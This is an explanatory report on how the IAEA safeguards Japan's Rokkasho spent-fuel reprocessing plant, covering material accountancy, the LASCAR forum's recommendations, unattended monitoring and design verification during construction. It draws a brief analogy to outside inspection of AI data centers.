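# Unattended Monitoring at Japan's Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant and What It Suggests for AI Data Centers

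## Why a large reprocessing plant is hard to safeguard

The Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant is a chemical plant in Aomori Prefecture, at the northern end of Japan's main island. It reprocesses spent fuel from nuclear power stations, which means dissolving the fuel in acid and separating the uranium and plutonium from the radioactive waste so that both metals can go into new fuel. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), a consortium of power utilities and nuclear companies, operates the plant, which uses French technology. After two decades of testing and delay, the plant has still not entered commercial service.

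Plutonium is also a bomb material. Japan has no nuclear weapons, and since it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976 it has had to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none of its nuclear material is used to make them. These checks are called safeguards. At Rokkasho they rely heavily on unattended systems, instruments that record data continuously with no inspector present. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, called the plant the largest challenge the agency had faced. Outside inspectors checking what a large AI data center is computing would probably face some of the same problems, because such a center also runs day and night and they couldn't tell what it is doing by walking through it.

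### The process route

Fresh reactor fuel is mostly uranium. In the reactor, some of that uranium absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. According to JNFL, spent fuel is still about 96% uranium and contains up to 1% plutonium. Most of the rest is fission products, the fragments of split atoms, which are so radioactive that every later step happens behind thick shielding.

The fuel arrives at Rokkasho in heavy casks as assemblies, which are bundles of long metal tubes with the uranium inside. Operators lower the assemblies into a storage pool that can hold 3,000 tonnes, nearly four years' supply. The fuel cools for more than four years in total, first at the power station and then in the pool. Safeguards are fairly simple up to this point because each assembly is a single object that nobody is meant to open, so an inspector can count the assemblies and check their identities.

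*Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New Reprocessing Facilities* (Durst, Therios and colleagues, 2007) describes the next steps. A machine in a shielded cell shears the assembly into short pieces, which drop into a rotating dissolver full of hot nitric acid. The acid dissolves the fuel and leaves the hulls, the empty pieces of metal tube. The plutonium is now part of a uniform-looking liquid, so there are no longer separate items to count.

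A centrifuge removes solids from the liquid, which then flows into the input accountability tank. Here the operator measures its volume and takes samples to find out how much uranium and plutonium each liter contains. Ehinger and Johnson describe this as the first high-accuracy measurement in the plant. Until then, the only figure for the fuel's plutonium content is one the power station calculates from the fuel's history in the reactor. If the power station calculates that an assembly contains 5 kg of plutonium and the operator measures 4.9 kg in the tank, nobody can tell immediately whether 100 grams went missing or the calculation was off. Safeguards specialists call this gap a shipper/receiver difference.

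To separate the uranium and plutonium from the fission products, the plant runs the acid solution in one direction and an organic solvent, 30% tributyl phosphate, in the other. The two metals move into the solvent, and the fission products stay in the acid. Further cycles wash the metals back out of the solvent and separate them from each other, producing one stream of purified uranium nitrate and another of purified plutonium nitrate. Evaporators concentrate both. The plutonium solution then goes to an output accountability tank, where the operator again measures volume and takes a sample.

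Finally, the plant mixes the plutonium solution with some of the uranium solution and heats the mixture into a powder of mixed uranium-plutonium oxide (MOX), with a nominal plutonium content of 50%. Most of the uranium becomes a separate uranium oxide product. The MOX powder goes into containers stored in a vault, so inspectors can again count individual items.

Several side units support this main line. They turn the most radioactive liquid into glass, concentrate the weaker liquid wastes, and scrub and filter the gases before they leave through a 100-meter stack. Durst and colleagues say inspectors must also verify what comes out of many of these units. Otherwise, someone could divert nuclear material through a waste pipe even if the product vault were well guarded.

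The final mixing step does not help inspectors much. JNFL presents it as a protection in its own right because the plant never recovers plutonium on its own. That is true of the final product, but a stream of pure plutonium nitrate exists upstream of the mixing. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022 edition) also gives the same estimate, one to three weeks, for converting plutonium nitrate, plutonium oxide or unirradiated MOX into bomb components, with mixtures toward the upper end. *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants*, the IAEA's 2019 guide for plant designers, gives little weight to chemical barriers in general, because a state able to run such a process is probably able to modify it.

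### What the IAEA must detect

The 2019 guide lists three activities that safeguards at a reprocessing plant have to rule out. The first is diversion, the removal of plutonium or uranium that the operator has declared. The second is the processing of undeclared fuel, which would let an inspected plant produce plutonium secretly without affecting the accounts of the declared fuel. The third is the undeclared separation of other usable elements, such as neptunium.

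The IAEA also has to decide how much missing plutonium matters. It uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which is larger than the critical mass because it allows for material lost in conversion and manufacture.

How quickly the IAEA must detect a diversion depends on how quickly a state could use the material in a weapon. The agency assumes that the state has already built the weapon's other parts and practiced the conversion with substitute materials. Converting plutonium metal into finished components would then take 7 to 10 days. Plutonium in spent fuel would take one to three months because it would first have to be separated. The IAEA based its timeliness goals on these estimates in the 2001 edition of the glossary, which calls for detection within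 one month for separated plutonium and within three months for plutonium in spent fuel. A reprocessing plant separates plutonium from spent fuel and so shortens the time a state would need to use it. According to the IAEA paper *Safeguarding reprocessing plants*, comprehensive safeguards agreements direct inspection toward such stages, so plants with separated plutonium get the most intensive safeguards.

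The 2001 glossary allows the one-month goal to be extended in a country where the IAEA has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. The IAEA first reached that conclusion for Japan in 2004. Still, Durst and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Rokkasho for the IAEA, set the objective for the large plants they were studying in 2007 as detecting the diversion of 8 kg of plutonium within one month.

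These goals cover both abrupt diversion, in which someone takes a significant quantity at once, and protracted diversion, in which someone takes small amounts until they add up to 8 kg. The glossary also lists ways to hide either one: falsifying records, tampering with cameras, borrowing material from another site for the length of an inspection, or removing amounts small enough to pass for measurement error.

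The plant's size makes this much harder. Rokkasho is designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. At about 1% plutonium, that fuel contains roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium, or 1,000 significant quantities of 8 kg, each about enough for a bomb. Spread evenly over the year, one significant quantity passes through the plant every nine hours. Somebody who wanted to divert 8 kg within a year would need to take about 22 grams a day, or one part in a thousand of the flow.

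Before Rokkasho, nobody had asked the IAEA to give full assurance about a commercial reprocessing plant of this size in a country without nuclear weapons. Britain and France have built plants as large or larger. TEPCO's *History and current status of reprocessing agreements* lists annual capacities of 1,200 tonnes for the British THORP plant and 1,000 for the French UP-3. But both countries have nuclear weapons, and the IAEA applies safeguards there only to what each state offers.

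### Material balances and continuous operation

The basic method of safeguards resembles bookkeeping. The amount of nuclear material an area of the plant should hold at the end of a period is the amount it held at the start, plus what came in, minus what went out. The difference between this and the amount measured at the end is the material unaccounted for, or MUF.

Suppose a set of tanks holds 100 kg of plutonium at the start of a month. During the month, 660 kg flow in and 650 kg flow out, so the tanks should hold 110 kg. The operator measures 108 kg, which leaves 2 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF). That plutonium may be in a pipe, or it may have left the site. The difference may also be measurement error, since every measurement has some error and the error grows with the amount of plutonium that passes through.

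For this to work, the IAEA and the operator divide a plant into material balance areas. An area qualifies if somebody can determine the quantity of nuclear material in every transfer across its boundary and can also determine the stock inside it. The 2019 guide sketches a division into four:

| Material balance area | What the separate account is good for |
|---|---|
| Fuel receipt, shearing and dissolving | Keeps the power stations' calculated values, and the errors in them, out of the other accounts |
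| Main chemical process | Follows the material while its form and composition change |
| Waste handling | Holds the streams that are hardest to measure |
| Product storage | Isolates any dispute over what the plant ships |

With a single account for the whole plant, a loss of 2 kg could be anywhere. Separate accounts narrow the search.

All this depends on measuring the stock, which is difficult while a plant is running. A facility that handles material in loose form, as liquid, powder or gas, is called a bulk-handling facility. Some of its stock sits in tanks, but some is in pipes, pumps and evaporators where no instrument can reach it. A small plant can avoid this problem by processing one customer's fuel in a short campaign, then draining and rinsing the equipment and measuring everything before the next campaign begins.

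A large commercial plant cannot stop often to empty its process for inventory and still make money. This difficulty first appeared at Barnwell in South Carolina, which American companies built in the 1970s to process 5 tonnes of fuel a day for 200 to 250 days a year. Johnson and Ehinger (2010) point out in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* that continuous running eliminated the periodic run-downs and wash-outs that had made inventory-taking easier. The IAEA never had to solve the problem at Barnwell, because a presidential directive suspended commercial reprocessing in the United States in 1977. Rokkasho has the same problem. Its operator can empty the process for a thorough inventory once a year, but that is too infrequent to meet the goal of detecting a diversion within a month. Between these inventories, inspectors have to estimate how much nuclear material is in the plant while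 it is running.

Inspectors also cannot enter the process cells once the plant has handled spent fuel, because of the radiation. The IAEA writes in its 2019 guide that verifying a large plant by measurement alone, which suits a small one, would take huge resources from both the operator and the agency. Durst and colleagues go further and say that accountancy alone cannot meet the goal at a plant of this size. Other measures have to fill the gaps, and the earlier plants had already shown what some of them might be.

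### What earlier plants taught

The IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant in 1969, at West Valley in New York State. The United States had invited the agency to follow fuel from two reactors through the plant for practice. Inspectors stayed nearby during each campaign and came in for the important measurements. According to Ehinger and Johnson, they mostly watched the operator's staff and recorded readings from the operator's own instruments. An inspector working this way can catch a copying error but not a gauge that shows the wrong number.

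West Valley's customers did better at checking the plant's measurements. The utilities wanted credit for every gram of recovered plutonium, so they hired agents to witness measurements, and these agents eventually began sending diluted samples to their own laboratories. The IAEA later adopted the same practice. It also learned that it had arrived too late to influence anything at West Valley, because the plant was already running. Even in the years that followed, operators had to notify the agency only six months before startup, long after the plant's structure had been built.

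The plant at Karlsruhe in West Germany ran from 1971 to 1990. It processed about 30 tonnes of fuel a year and produced around 300 kg of plutonium, fewer than 40 significant quantities. Because it ran continuously, inspectors were on duty or on call at all hours. They made the first attempt at solution monitoring there, following the liquid from tank to tank by its level and other readings. Pen recorders drew the state of each tank on moving strips of paper, and inspectors copied the events for 25 selected tanks by hand.

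The data belonged to the operator, and nobody had authenticated them as genuine. Ehinger and Johnson still consider them valuable, because a cheat would have had to falsify many recorders consistently. Inspectors used the charts several times to settle discrepancies. Ehinger and Johnson even find the old plant's records easier to read than those of its digital successors, because inspectors could glance at the paper to see what a tank was doing, while later inspectors had to search a database.

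Karlsruhe also showed how plutonium can go missing from the accounts without anyone taking it. Tiny particles of undissolved fuel were passing into the process. The operator filtered its samples before analyzing them, so the laboratory never measured the plutonium in the particles. IAEA staff suspected that this plutonium was adding to the shipper/receiver difference in the first material balance area, then passing into the high-level waste and adding to the MUF in the second. The amounts were certainly very small, though specialists still disagree about how small. An inspector cannot tell from the accounts whether plutonium was lost in this way or taken.

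Tokai, northeast of Tokyo, was the direct forerunner of Rokkasho. In practice it handled about 100 tonnes of fuel a year, which at 1% plutonium would be some 125 significant quantities. Whenever it ran, the IAEA kept one inspector on each of three shifts and sent more for a monthly inventory. For that inventory the operator had to declare where all the plutonium was at one agreed moment, even though material was moving through the process. The operator and the IAEA worked out rules to make this possible, chiefly by having as much of the liquid as possible in calibrated tanks at that moment rather than in the pipework.

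Much of the technology that Rokkasho uses was tested earlier at Tokai. From 1978 to 1981, France, Japan, the United States and the IAEA ran the Tokai Advanced Safeguards Technology Exercise (TASTEX) there. The program replaced water-filled pressure gauges with far more accurate electronic ones and explored ways to measure plutonium concentration with radiation. It also promoted solution monitoring and near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator closes the material balance every few days or weeks while the plant runs. Specialists began studying near-real-time accountancy at Tokai in 1978, but the IAEA did not begin using it there until 1991.

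In 1987 the IAEA started an improvement plan for Tokai that addressed 28 needs and lasted about ten years. The agency concluded that it did not understand the plant's operations well enough, that it had had little or no say in the early design, and that the plant's builders and operators had not made safeguards a priority. Early retrofitted equipment had proved unusable or inadequate. Ehinger and Johnson call it nearly impossible to install data lines in a finished plant, and the parties gave up on an unattended sampling system for Tokai because installing one would have been too intrusive and too expensive.

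Shirley Johnson, who inspected at both Karlsruhe and Tokai before working on Rokkasho, concluded from this that Rokkasho needed monitoring of volume, flow and concentration. She told Cohen in *Safeguards for Reprocessing* that the builders had to include it from the start because nobody could retrofit it. Tokai supports a slightly weaker claim. Engineers added solution monitoring there after construction, and Johnson and Ehinger found it of significant value despite its limits. Retrofitting can work, but it happens late and piecemeal, and the inspectors never got some of what they wanted.

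### The three parties and the site

JNFL, which operates Rokkasho, measures the plant's nuclear material, keeps the accounts and declares the results. The Japanese state checks the declarations, carries out its own inspections and reports to the IAEA. The IAEA verifies the declarations and draws its own conclusions.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019) describes how several Japanese bodies share safeguards work. The Authority has been responsible for safeguards since April 2013 and acts through its Japan Safeguards Office. The Nuclear Material Control Center, a mainly government-funded foundation with about 160 staff, carries out most state inspections. The foreign ministry passes official messages to the IAEA. The Safeguards Office and the Control Center both have staff at Rokkasho, who meet IAEA staff there every day.

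The Nuclear Regulation Authority gives timeliness, a high level of assurance and efficiency as the reasons for unattended systems. A camera or pressure gauge can operate through the night and in places where a person would receive a dangerous dose of radiation. The location probably strengthened the case, although neither the Authority nor JNFL names it as a reason. Rokkasho is a village in the far north of Honshu, far from the regulator's headquarters in Tokyo and much farther from Vienna. Staffing one post there around the clock takes several people willing to live nearby or keep traveling, and a specialist needed at short notice may be a day or more away.

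The saving in staff is limited. Johnson estimated that the central computer system that gathers the monitoring data saves four or five inspectors during full operation. JNFL states that inspectors remain stationed at the plant whenever it is running.

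## The LASCAR forum and the design of the safeguards approach

When the IAEA began preparing for Rokkasho in 1987, its experience inspecting continuously running plants came from Karlsruhe and Tokai. Rokkasho was to have eight times Tokai's throughput. Ehinger and Johnson recall that the IAEA had no model or guideline for a plant of this size, and that people in other countries doubted the agency could cope.

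Through the mid-1980s, the IAEA's goal for accountancy was to be able to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium or 3.3% of a plant's annual plutonium throughput, whichever was larger. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, explains this rule. OTA assumed that the fuel contains 0.8% plutonium, slightly less than the 1% used above, which gives a plant of Rokkasho's size a throughput of 6.4 tonnes of plutonium a year. At such a plant, the IAEA could have missed a loss of up to 211 kg, or 26 significant quantities, and still met its goal. The IAEA had dropped the rule by 1991, but this did not make the measurements more accurate. Critics such as Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose 1990 paper OTA cites, concluded that measurements could not reliably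 reveal the loss of even several significant quantities from a large plant.

In 1987 Japan offered the IAEA extra money to study the problem. Kurihara's *The Conclusions of the LASCAR Forum* describes the purpose as a detailed review of the relevant technology, to give the agency a basis for designing safeguards. The result was a forum of outside experts called LASCAR, short for Large Scale Reprocessing.

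### Who took part

The forum brought together more than 50 experts from France, West Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, also took part. Marsh's *Safeguards In The Chemical Separation Area of a Reprocessing Plant* dates the formal start to October 1988 and explains that the five states operated large reprocessing plants, intended to, or were developing safeguards techniques for them. The United States presumably belonged to the last group, since its laboratories had continued testing safeguards equipment at Barnwell until the plant closed in 1983.

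*A Progress Report on LASCAR* (Jennekens and Someya, 1990) shows that plant operators also took part in the forum. Marsh worked for British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), which was building the THORP plant. According to Hansard (1992), the record of the British Parliament, Britain typically sent one official and two industry representatives to a meeting.

The members could therefore discuss actual plants. OTA lists four in which LASCAR was involved: Rokkasho, THORP, the French UP-3 and a German plant at Wackersdorf that was later canceled. These plants were designed to process about four times as much fuel as those built in the 1970s. Their plutonium throughput and inventories would be 10 to 50 times what the IAEA was used to.

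The work took four years and 19 plenary and working group sessions. According to a British minister's answer in Hansard's *Reprocessing Plants*, the third plenary took place in Avignon in June 1990, and the forum sent no report to that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because its work was incomplete. The fifth and last plenary took place in Japan in May 1992, and the IAEA published the results as the *Report of the Lascar Forum* (1992).

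### The seven areas of recommendation

The members concluded that a wide range of techniques was available and that a suitable combination could safeguard a large plant effectively. They did not think measurement alone could do so. Johnson and Ehinger report that the forum recognized that the available measurements were too insensitive and unreliable to detect the diversion of a significant quantity in time, and could not be relied on to reveal misuse of the plant. Most of the recommendations compensate for these weaknesses.

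The forum wanted the operator and the state to submit design information early. The IAEA could then specify the equipment and measurements it needed and estimate the staff and money required. This exchange was to continue throughout the plant's life.

The members recommended near-real-time accountancy to meet the one-month detection goal, but warned that it would need more accurate measurements than were then available. Inspectors would also need either instruments that analyze the material as it flows or another way to track it between measurements. The forum therefore recommended unattended process monitoring, which Johnson and Ehinger describe as the centerpiece of the approach later adopted at Rokkasho.

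Inspectors use containment and surveillance measures, meaning barriers, seals and cameras, to check that nobody has touched a container since it was measured. This unbroken evidence is called continuity of knowledge, and it means they don't have to measure the container again. The forum recommended using such measures wherever possible, above all in storage areas. For material that is difficult to reach, it recommended using two systems at once, so that if one fails, the other can preserve the evidence and nobody has to retrieve the material.

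The members preferred that inspectors have their own instruments. But because space inside a plant and the IAEA's budget are both limited, they accepted that inspectors would sometimes have to rely on the operator's. In those cases they called for authentication, meaning measures that show that the data come from the stated instrument and that nobody has altered or replaced them.

The forum also said that data collection and evaluation had to be computerized, and that inspectors should have access to the operator's accounting systems. At Tokai, the operator had handed over its data on diskettes. A plant with continuous monitoring would produce far more data, and inspectors would need the results much sooner.

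Time was another reason for an analytical laboratory on the site. OTA reports that preparing a sample, shipping it to the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna and evaluating the result could take up to three months, far too long to meet the one-month goal. The agency also could not always be sure that nobody had altered a sample before shipment. A laboratory at the plant would shorten the wait and reduce shipping costs.

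The last recommendation was for the IAEA, the state and the operator to identify their continuing research needs. It was less specific than the others, but several of them depended on it because near-real-time accountancy required better measurements than anyone could yet make.

### The project office and its funding

In 1991, while the forum was still meeting, the IAEA set up a JNFL Project Office in its safeguards department. The office had to design a safeguards approach for Rokkasho and introduce it as the plant was built, at a cost that the agency, Japan, JNFL and other member states could afford.

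In its early years the office chose measuring and monitoring systems and worked out how to check the plant's design. Later it refined the approach, wrote inspection procedures and developed the computer system that gathers the data. Five senior staff members headed the project in turn between 1991 and 2006. Ehinger and Johnson consider turnover a general problem for the IAEA, because a state and an operator may negotiate for years with an agency whose staff keep changing.

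In its final stage the project had a team of about 35, drawn from inspection, technical support, information technology, planning and the IAEA's laboratory. Some were cost-free experts, specialists whom a government or company pays to work at the agency. These experts came from the five states that had taken part in LASCAR. JNFL also provided an expert to work with the safeguards team in Vienna, which Ehinger and Johnson say made communication with Japan clearer and faster. A critic might reasonably question this arrangement, because it also gave the company under inspection a representative in the team designing the inspections.

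Japan still lends experts to the IAEA. A task list from the Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC) includes an actinide chemist and a MOX fuel specialist from 2023, and a radiochemist from November 2025. It also lists technical support for the Rokkasho laboratory since 2001.

The IAEA, the Japanese government and JNFL shared the project's costs. Other member states contributed much of the development work, and some of the equipment, through their support programs for the agency. Johnson and Ehinger say that accountancy and safeguards systems at a large commercial reprocessing plant cost more than the IAEA can afford. They concluded in their earlier report that the operator has to carry the largest share of the burden.

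Such an arrangement works only if the parties cooperate. *Collaboration Between the IAEA, Japan State Authorities, and JNFL* (Johnson, Iwamoto et al., 2016) argues that the three could not have agreed on an approach without a high level of collaboration. This is the participants' own assessment, since the paper was written by people from JNFL, the IAEA and the Control Center, along with a consultant who had worked on the project. The IAEA drew on the three parties' experience for a guide on working with states and operators.

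### Advice that proved costly

*Nonproliferation Policy and Safeguards R&D Initiatives in Japan* (Naito 2006) presents the Rokkasho system as based on LASCAR's findings. The plant did get near-real-time accountancy, solution monitoring, extended surveillance, automated data collection and an on-site laboratory. But Ehinger and Johnson say that some of these measures were more expensive and technologically demanding than the forum's members had anticipated.

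Ehinger and Johnson's main example is the sharing of instruments. In one passage, they write that the forum preferred independent instruments, with the operator's as a fallback. In another, they write that it recommended shared systems, preferably the operator's, to save money and space. Whichever the forum meant, the parties at Rokkasho shared many instruments, and most had little or no built-in authentication. Adding it later raised their cost significantly. Ehinger and Johnson now recommend separate instruments wherever possible and suspect that IAEA-owned equipment might have been cheaper in the end.

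Computerized data collection also cost more than it should have, because the IAEA started designing its system much too late. JNFL had to change the format of its declarations and the way it sent them. JNFL and the Japanese authorities had their own data systems, which had to work with the IAEA's while staying independent of it. Johnson and Ehinger call designing such systems when the plant is almost built "a costly and frustrating experience" for all three parties.

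The advice to use surveillance wherever possible led to about 70 camera systems. Inspectors spend a great deal of time reviewing the pictures, even with improved software. Ehinger and Johnson think more inventive automated systems could have replaced cameras in many of the difficult areas.

Near-real-time accountancy required JNFL to be able to declare how much plutonium was in the plant at almost any moment, including plutonium inside equipment where nobody could measure it directly. The company built scale models of an extraction column and an evaporator to work out formulas for estimating the amounts in such equipment.

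### What the forum could not settle

Operators knew things about running a large plant that inspectors did not, and only they could offer inspectors wider access. Howsley and four colleagues from BNFL, the French operator COGEMA, JNFL and the corporation that ran Tokai described the results in the IAEA's *Nuclear fuel cycle and reactor strategies* (1997). Safeguards agreements limit routine access to agreed "strategic points", but operators of large plutonium plants were by then admitting inspectors to nearly every point in the process. They were also sending process data to inspectors' computers in or near real time and training inspectors in how the plants worked. Howsley and colleagues concluded that LASCAR's findings "have been borne out in reality".

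Their evidence came largely from British and French plants, since Rokkasho was still under construction. The writers also had a commercial interest in the answer because, as they acknowledge, nuclear trade depends on international safeguards. Their paper shows that operators were willing to open up their plants, but not that inspectors would notice 8 kg of missing plutonium within a month. The writers argue against trying to quantify the assurance that openness provides. OTA agreed that design checks, surveillance and similar measures make important contributions, but found it very difficult to say how much they add, so for the critics the original question remained open.

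The forum's brief and membership may have discouraged it from answering that question. Japan paid for much of the work so that the IAEA could design safeguards for large plants, and all five states operated such plants, planned them or developed safeguards for them. Such a group was well placed to work out how to safeguard Rokkasho, but less likely to conclude that it couldn't be done. As late as 1995, OTA observed that the IAEA had neither considered that it might be unable to safeguard the plant nor demonstrated that it could.

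Staffing was another open question. OTA estimated that Rokkasho and THORP would each need roughly 45 inspectors, when the IAEA had about 200 inspectors and inspection assistants worldwide. In the same report, OTA calculated that a standard safeguards agreement allows at most 2,400 person-days of routine inspection a year at a plant of Rokkasho's size, the work of 10 full-time inspectors. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but even the lower one is about 5 percent of that staff for a single plant.

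The forum's advice was also general and still had to be turned into working arrangements. IAEA staff wrote in *Safeguarding reprocessing plants*, published the year after the forum ended, that getting existing measures to work at the new large plants would take extensive effort.

Timing limited the forum's influence on the plant itself. Johnson and Ehinger say that its recommendations had some effect on Rokkasho's design and operation but a much larger one on the safeguards approach. JNFL supplied preliminary design information very early, as the forum had advised. But JNFL's contracts made design changes very difficult, and the IAEA could not yet say what changes it needed because it had not settled on an approach. Ehinger and Johnson consider this somewhat expected. The project office opened in 1991 and construction began in 1993, so the office's staff had about two years to turn general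 advice into requirements that could still affect the design.

The plant's automated sampling system is one place where an earlier requirement might have helped. Inspectors need samples from many tanks at once to verify the stock at a single agreed moment, but the system's ability to provide them is limited. The IAEA worked around this by checking the stock about every ten days, with fewer samples each time.

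## Verifying the plant's design during construction

Every safeguards instrument at Rokkasho sits on a route that JNFL has declared. If someone built an extra pipe around the input accountability tank, dissolved fuel could flow through it without anyone measuring the plutonium. If that plutonium later left by another undeclared pipe, the accounts would still balance. Better instruments on the declared route wouldn't detect the diversion.

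The IAEA therefore checks the building as well as the material inside it. Inspectors confirm that the plant matches its declared drawings, and they repeat this check, called design information verification, for as long as the plant exists. According to *Design Information Verification for Nuclear Safeguards* (Bean, Metcalf and Durst, 2009), the purpose is to ensure that a facility's design and construction, including later modifications, do not create opportunities for proliferation.

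At Rokkasho, inspectors had to do much of this work during construction, while they could still walk into the process cells, the shielded rooms that contain the tanks and pipes, and measure what they saw. Radiation would later keep everyone out. Durst, Metcalf and colleagues (2009), in *Report of the Workshop on Nuclear Facility Design Information Examination and Verification*, describe the verification as a ten-year effort. They wrote for a group of specialists, including Ehinger, from American national laboratories.

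### From the questionnaire to the building site

Verification begins when the national authorities send the IAEA a form called the design information questionnaire. Its four parts cover the plant's purpose, capacity and location; its layout and the flow of nuclear material; the features that matter for accounting, containment and surveillance; and the accounting procedures, including the material balance areas. The authorities add to the form whenever the design changes.

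In April 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors called on states to provide preliminary design information as soon as they decided to build a facility, instead of six months before startup. JNFL's early submission let the IAEA visit the site early and plan its staffing.

IAEA staff then check whether the information in the documents is complete and consistent, and work out what equipment and procedures they will need. They also list the plant's essential equipment, without which it could not operate. This list is useful again decades later, because the IAEA treats a plant as capable of operating until inspectors verify that its essential equipment is gone or no longer works.

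According to the IAEA's 2019 guide, inspectors may visit the site before anyone has prepared the ground. They photograph the foundations, walls and ceilings while workers pour the concrete, because nobody can see inside them afterward. On later visits they measure rooms, trace pipes from end to end and identify every place where a pipe passes through a containment wall. They carry detailed building plans and look for anything the plans do not show.

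Besides the tanks and pipes that carry plutonium, inspectors look at control wiring, sampling lines, ventilation, and the storage of nitric acid and solvent. The chemicals matter because anyone secretly processing extra fuel would need extra supplies of them.

Durst and colleagues found that design verification relied heavily on each inspector's training, knowledge and experience. An inspector who has trouble reading a piping diagram, for example, is unlikely to notice an extra pipe in a room full of pipes. Among other things, Durst and colleagues recommended spending $100,000 on a year of extra training in reading engineering drawings.

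### Deciding what to check

Inspectors could not verify every relevant feature of a plant this size. Ehinger and Johnson report that the IAEA ranked the features by their importance for safeguards. Inspectors checked all of the most important features, a smaller share of the others, and only a small random sample of the lowest-ranked. They traced and documented the critical pipe runs.

Random checks are most likely to catch a cheat who has to alter many things. Suppose a plant has 200 similar pipe connections and inspectors check 20 of them, chosen at random. If someone has altered ten connections, the inspectors have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one, but if only one has been altered, the chance is one in ten. A cheat might need only a single pipe in the right place, so it made sense to check the critical routes in full.

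Sampling can also miss undeclared features, because inspectors draw the sample from those the operator has declared. They can find an undeclared pipe, for example, only by following a declared pipe and noticing a branch, or by finding a hole in a wall where the plans show none.

The IAEA advises designers to expect inspectors to choose different checks on each visit. This variation helps with the low-ranked features, because nobody on the site can know in advance which ones inspectors will skip.

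### Calibrating the tanks

JNFL's control system was to monitor hundreds of vessels. After reviewing the design information, the IAEA decided that slightly fewer than 100 of them mattered for safeguards, and it took part in calibrating those.

The instruments inside a tank measure pressure, which depends on the depth of the liquid, so the tank must be calibrated to determine how many liters each reading represents. A drawing gives only an approximate answer, because a real tank contains pipes and supports and never has exactly the shape drawn. The calibration team therefore used prover vessels, smaller containers of accurately known volume. They emptied a measured amount of liquid into the tank, recorded the pressure, and repeated this as the tank filled. One complete series of additions is called a calibration pass, and the results give an equation that converts pressure into volume.

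The IAEA divided the vessels into three grades:

| Importance of the vessel | What the IAEA did |
|---|---|
| Lower | Used the operator's calibration data to work out its own equation |
| Higher | Witnessed at least one pass and recorded the data independently |
| Highest | Fully inspected three passes |

In the lowest grade, inspectors could catch a mistake in JNFL's arithmetic but not a false reading in its data, the same weakness as at West Valley. In the middle grade, they saw the readings themselves. For the most important vessels, the three inspected passes also let them see how much the results varied between passes, and so how much random error to expect later.

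Calibrating the tanks also tested the accuracy of their drawings, because a tank with an undeclared compartment or drain would not fill as its drawing implied.

Johnson and Ehinger call the calibration work cumbersome, slow and demanding of resources. It also made later calibrations harder to compare with the first, because the team often set up its prover vessels inside the cells, next to the tanks. Once the cells have closed, anyone repeating the calibration must add the liquid from an accessible aisle, through lines that the first team may not have used. A different result could mean that the tank has changed or that some liquid stayed in the line. Ehinger and Johnson recommend installing a permanent calibration system at the start and using it for every calibration, including the first.

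### The fault in the input accountability tank

The input accountability tank was probably the most important vessel to get right, because it provided the plant's first accurate plutonium figure. The amount of plutonium is the volume of liquid multiplied by the concentration, so a 1% error in the volume causes a 1% error in the plutonium figure. If every volume reading were 1% too low, the accounts would omit 80 kg of Rokkasho's 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, or ten significant quantities.

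Before building this tank, the Japanese side built an exact copy at a demonstration facility to learn how the tank would operate and how well they could measure its contents.

The plant's tank still had a serious fault. Its level instruments used dip tubes, thin pipes that release air bubbles into the liquid so that the air pressure indicates the depth. The operator has to mix the liquid thoroughly before taking a sample, and the designers had put sheaths around the tubes to keep them stable during mixing. But air collected under the sheaths instead of bubbling away freely. The pressure in the tubes then no longer matched the liquid's depth, so the electronic gauges gave incorrect readings.

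The fault was discovered during cold commissioning, when staff test the equipment without radioactive material. The IAEA asked for a change, and JNFL had to cut the sheaths away, which Ehinger and Johnson say took a great deal of time and money. Fortunately, workers could still reach the tank, which would not have been possible a few years later.

Neither of the two reports by Ehinger and Johnson explains why the copy did not reveal the fault. The tests may not have reproduced the plant's airflow and mixing, or the people running them may have had no independent measure of the volume to compare with the gauges. Johnson and Ehinger still strongly encourage such trials, but they want the IAEA and the state to take an active part in verifying the results. The operator had reason to test whether the tank worked well enough to run the plant, while inspectors needed to know whether its readings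 were accurate to a fraction of a percent.

Verification can also find honest mistakes, as it did with the sheaths. Nobody has suggested that anyone meant to falsify the readings. Comparing the tank with its drawings would not have been enough, because the tank could have matched them perfectly and still produced wrong readings.

### Preserving the results

Contractors kept working after inspectors had checked a cell, and any change they made to it would have invalidated the check. They could have installed an extra pipe in far less time than the plant took to build. Johnson and Ehinger consider this the biggest challenge of the whole verification effort. Inspectors therefore rechecked a random selection of the cell designs just before workers closed the cells permanently.

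According to the 2019 guide, inspectors can then put seals on the entrances. Commissioning engineers sometimes need to return for further work, in which case an inspector can watch them and restore the seals when they finish.

Ehinger and Johnson acknowledge that efforts to maintain continuity of knowledge at Rokkasho did not always succeed, but they do not say which checks were affected. Inspectors could in theory re-verify some of the critical pipe runs, but only with great difficulty.

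Photographs and notes are weak evidence of what a crowded cell looked like years earlier. The JNFL Project Office therefore asked the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, to develop a three-dimensional laser rangefinder, which records the shape of a whole room. *Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification* (Jung, Lebrun and colleagues) explains how inspectors use it.

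The scanner usually stands on a tripod and uses a laser beam to measure the distance to surrounding surfaces. The beam cannot reach behind a tank or a thick pipe, so the inspector moves the scanner and scans again from other positions. Software combines the scans into a three-dimensional reference model. The inspector compares this model with the operator's drawings or computer model, and can also use the reference model to measure pipe diameters and distances that would be impossible to measure with ordinary tools.

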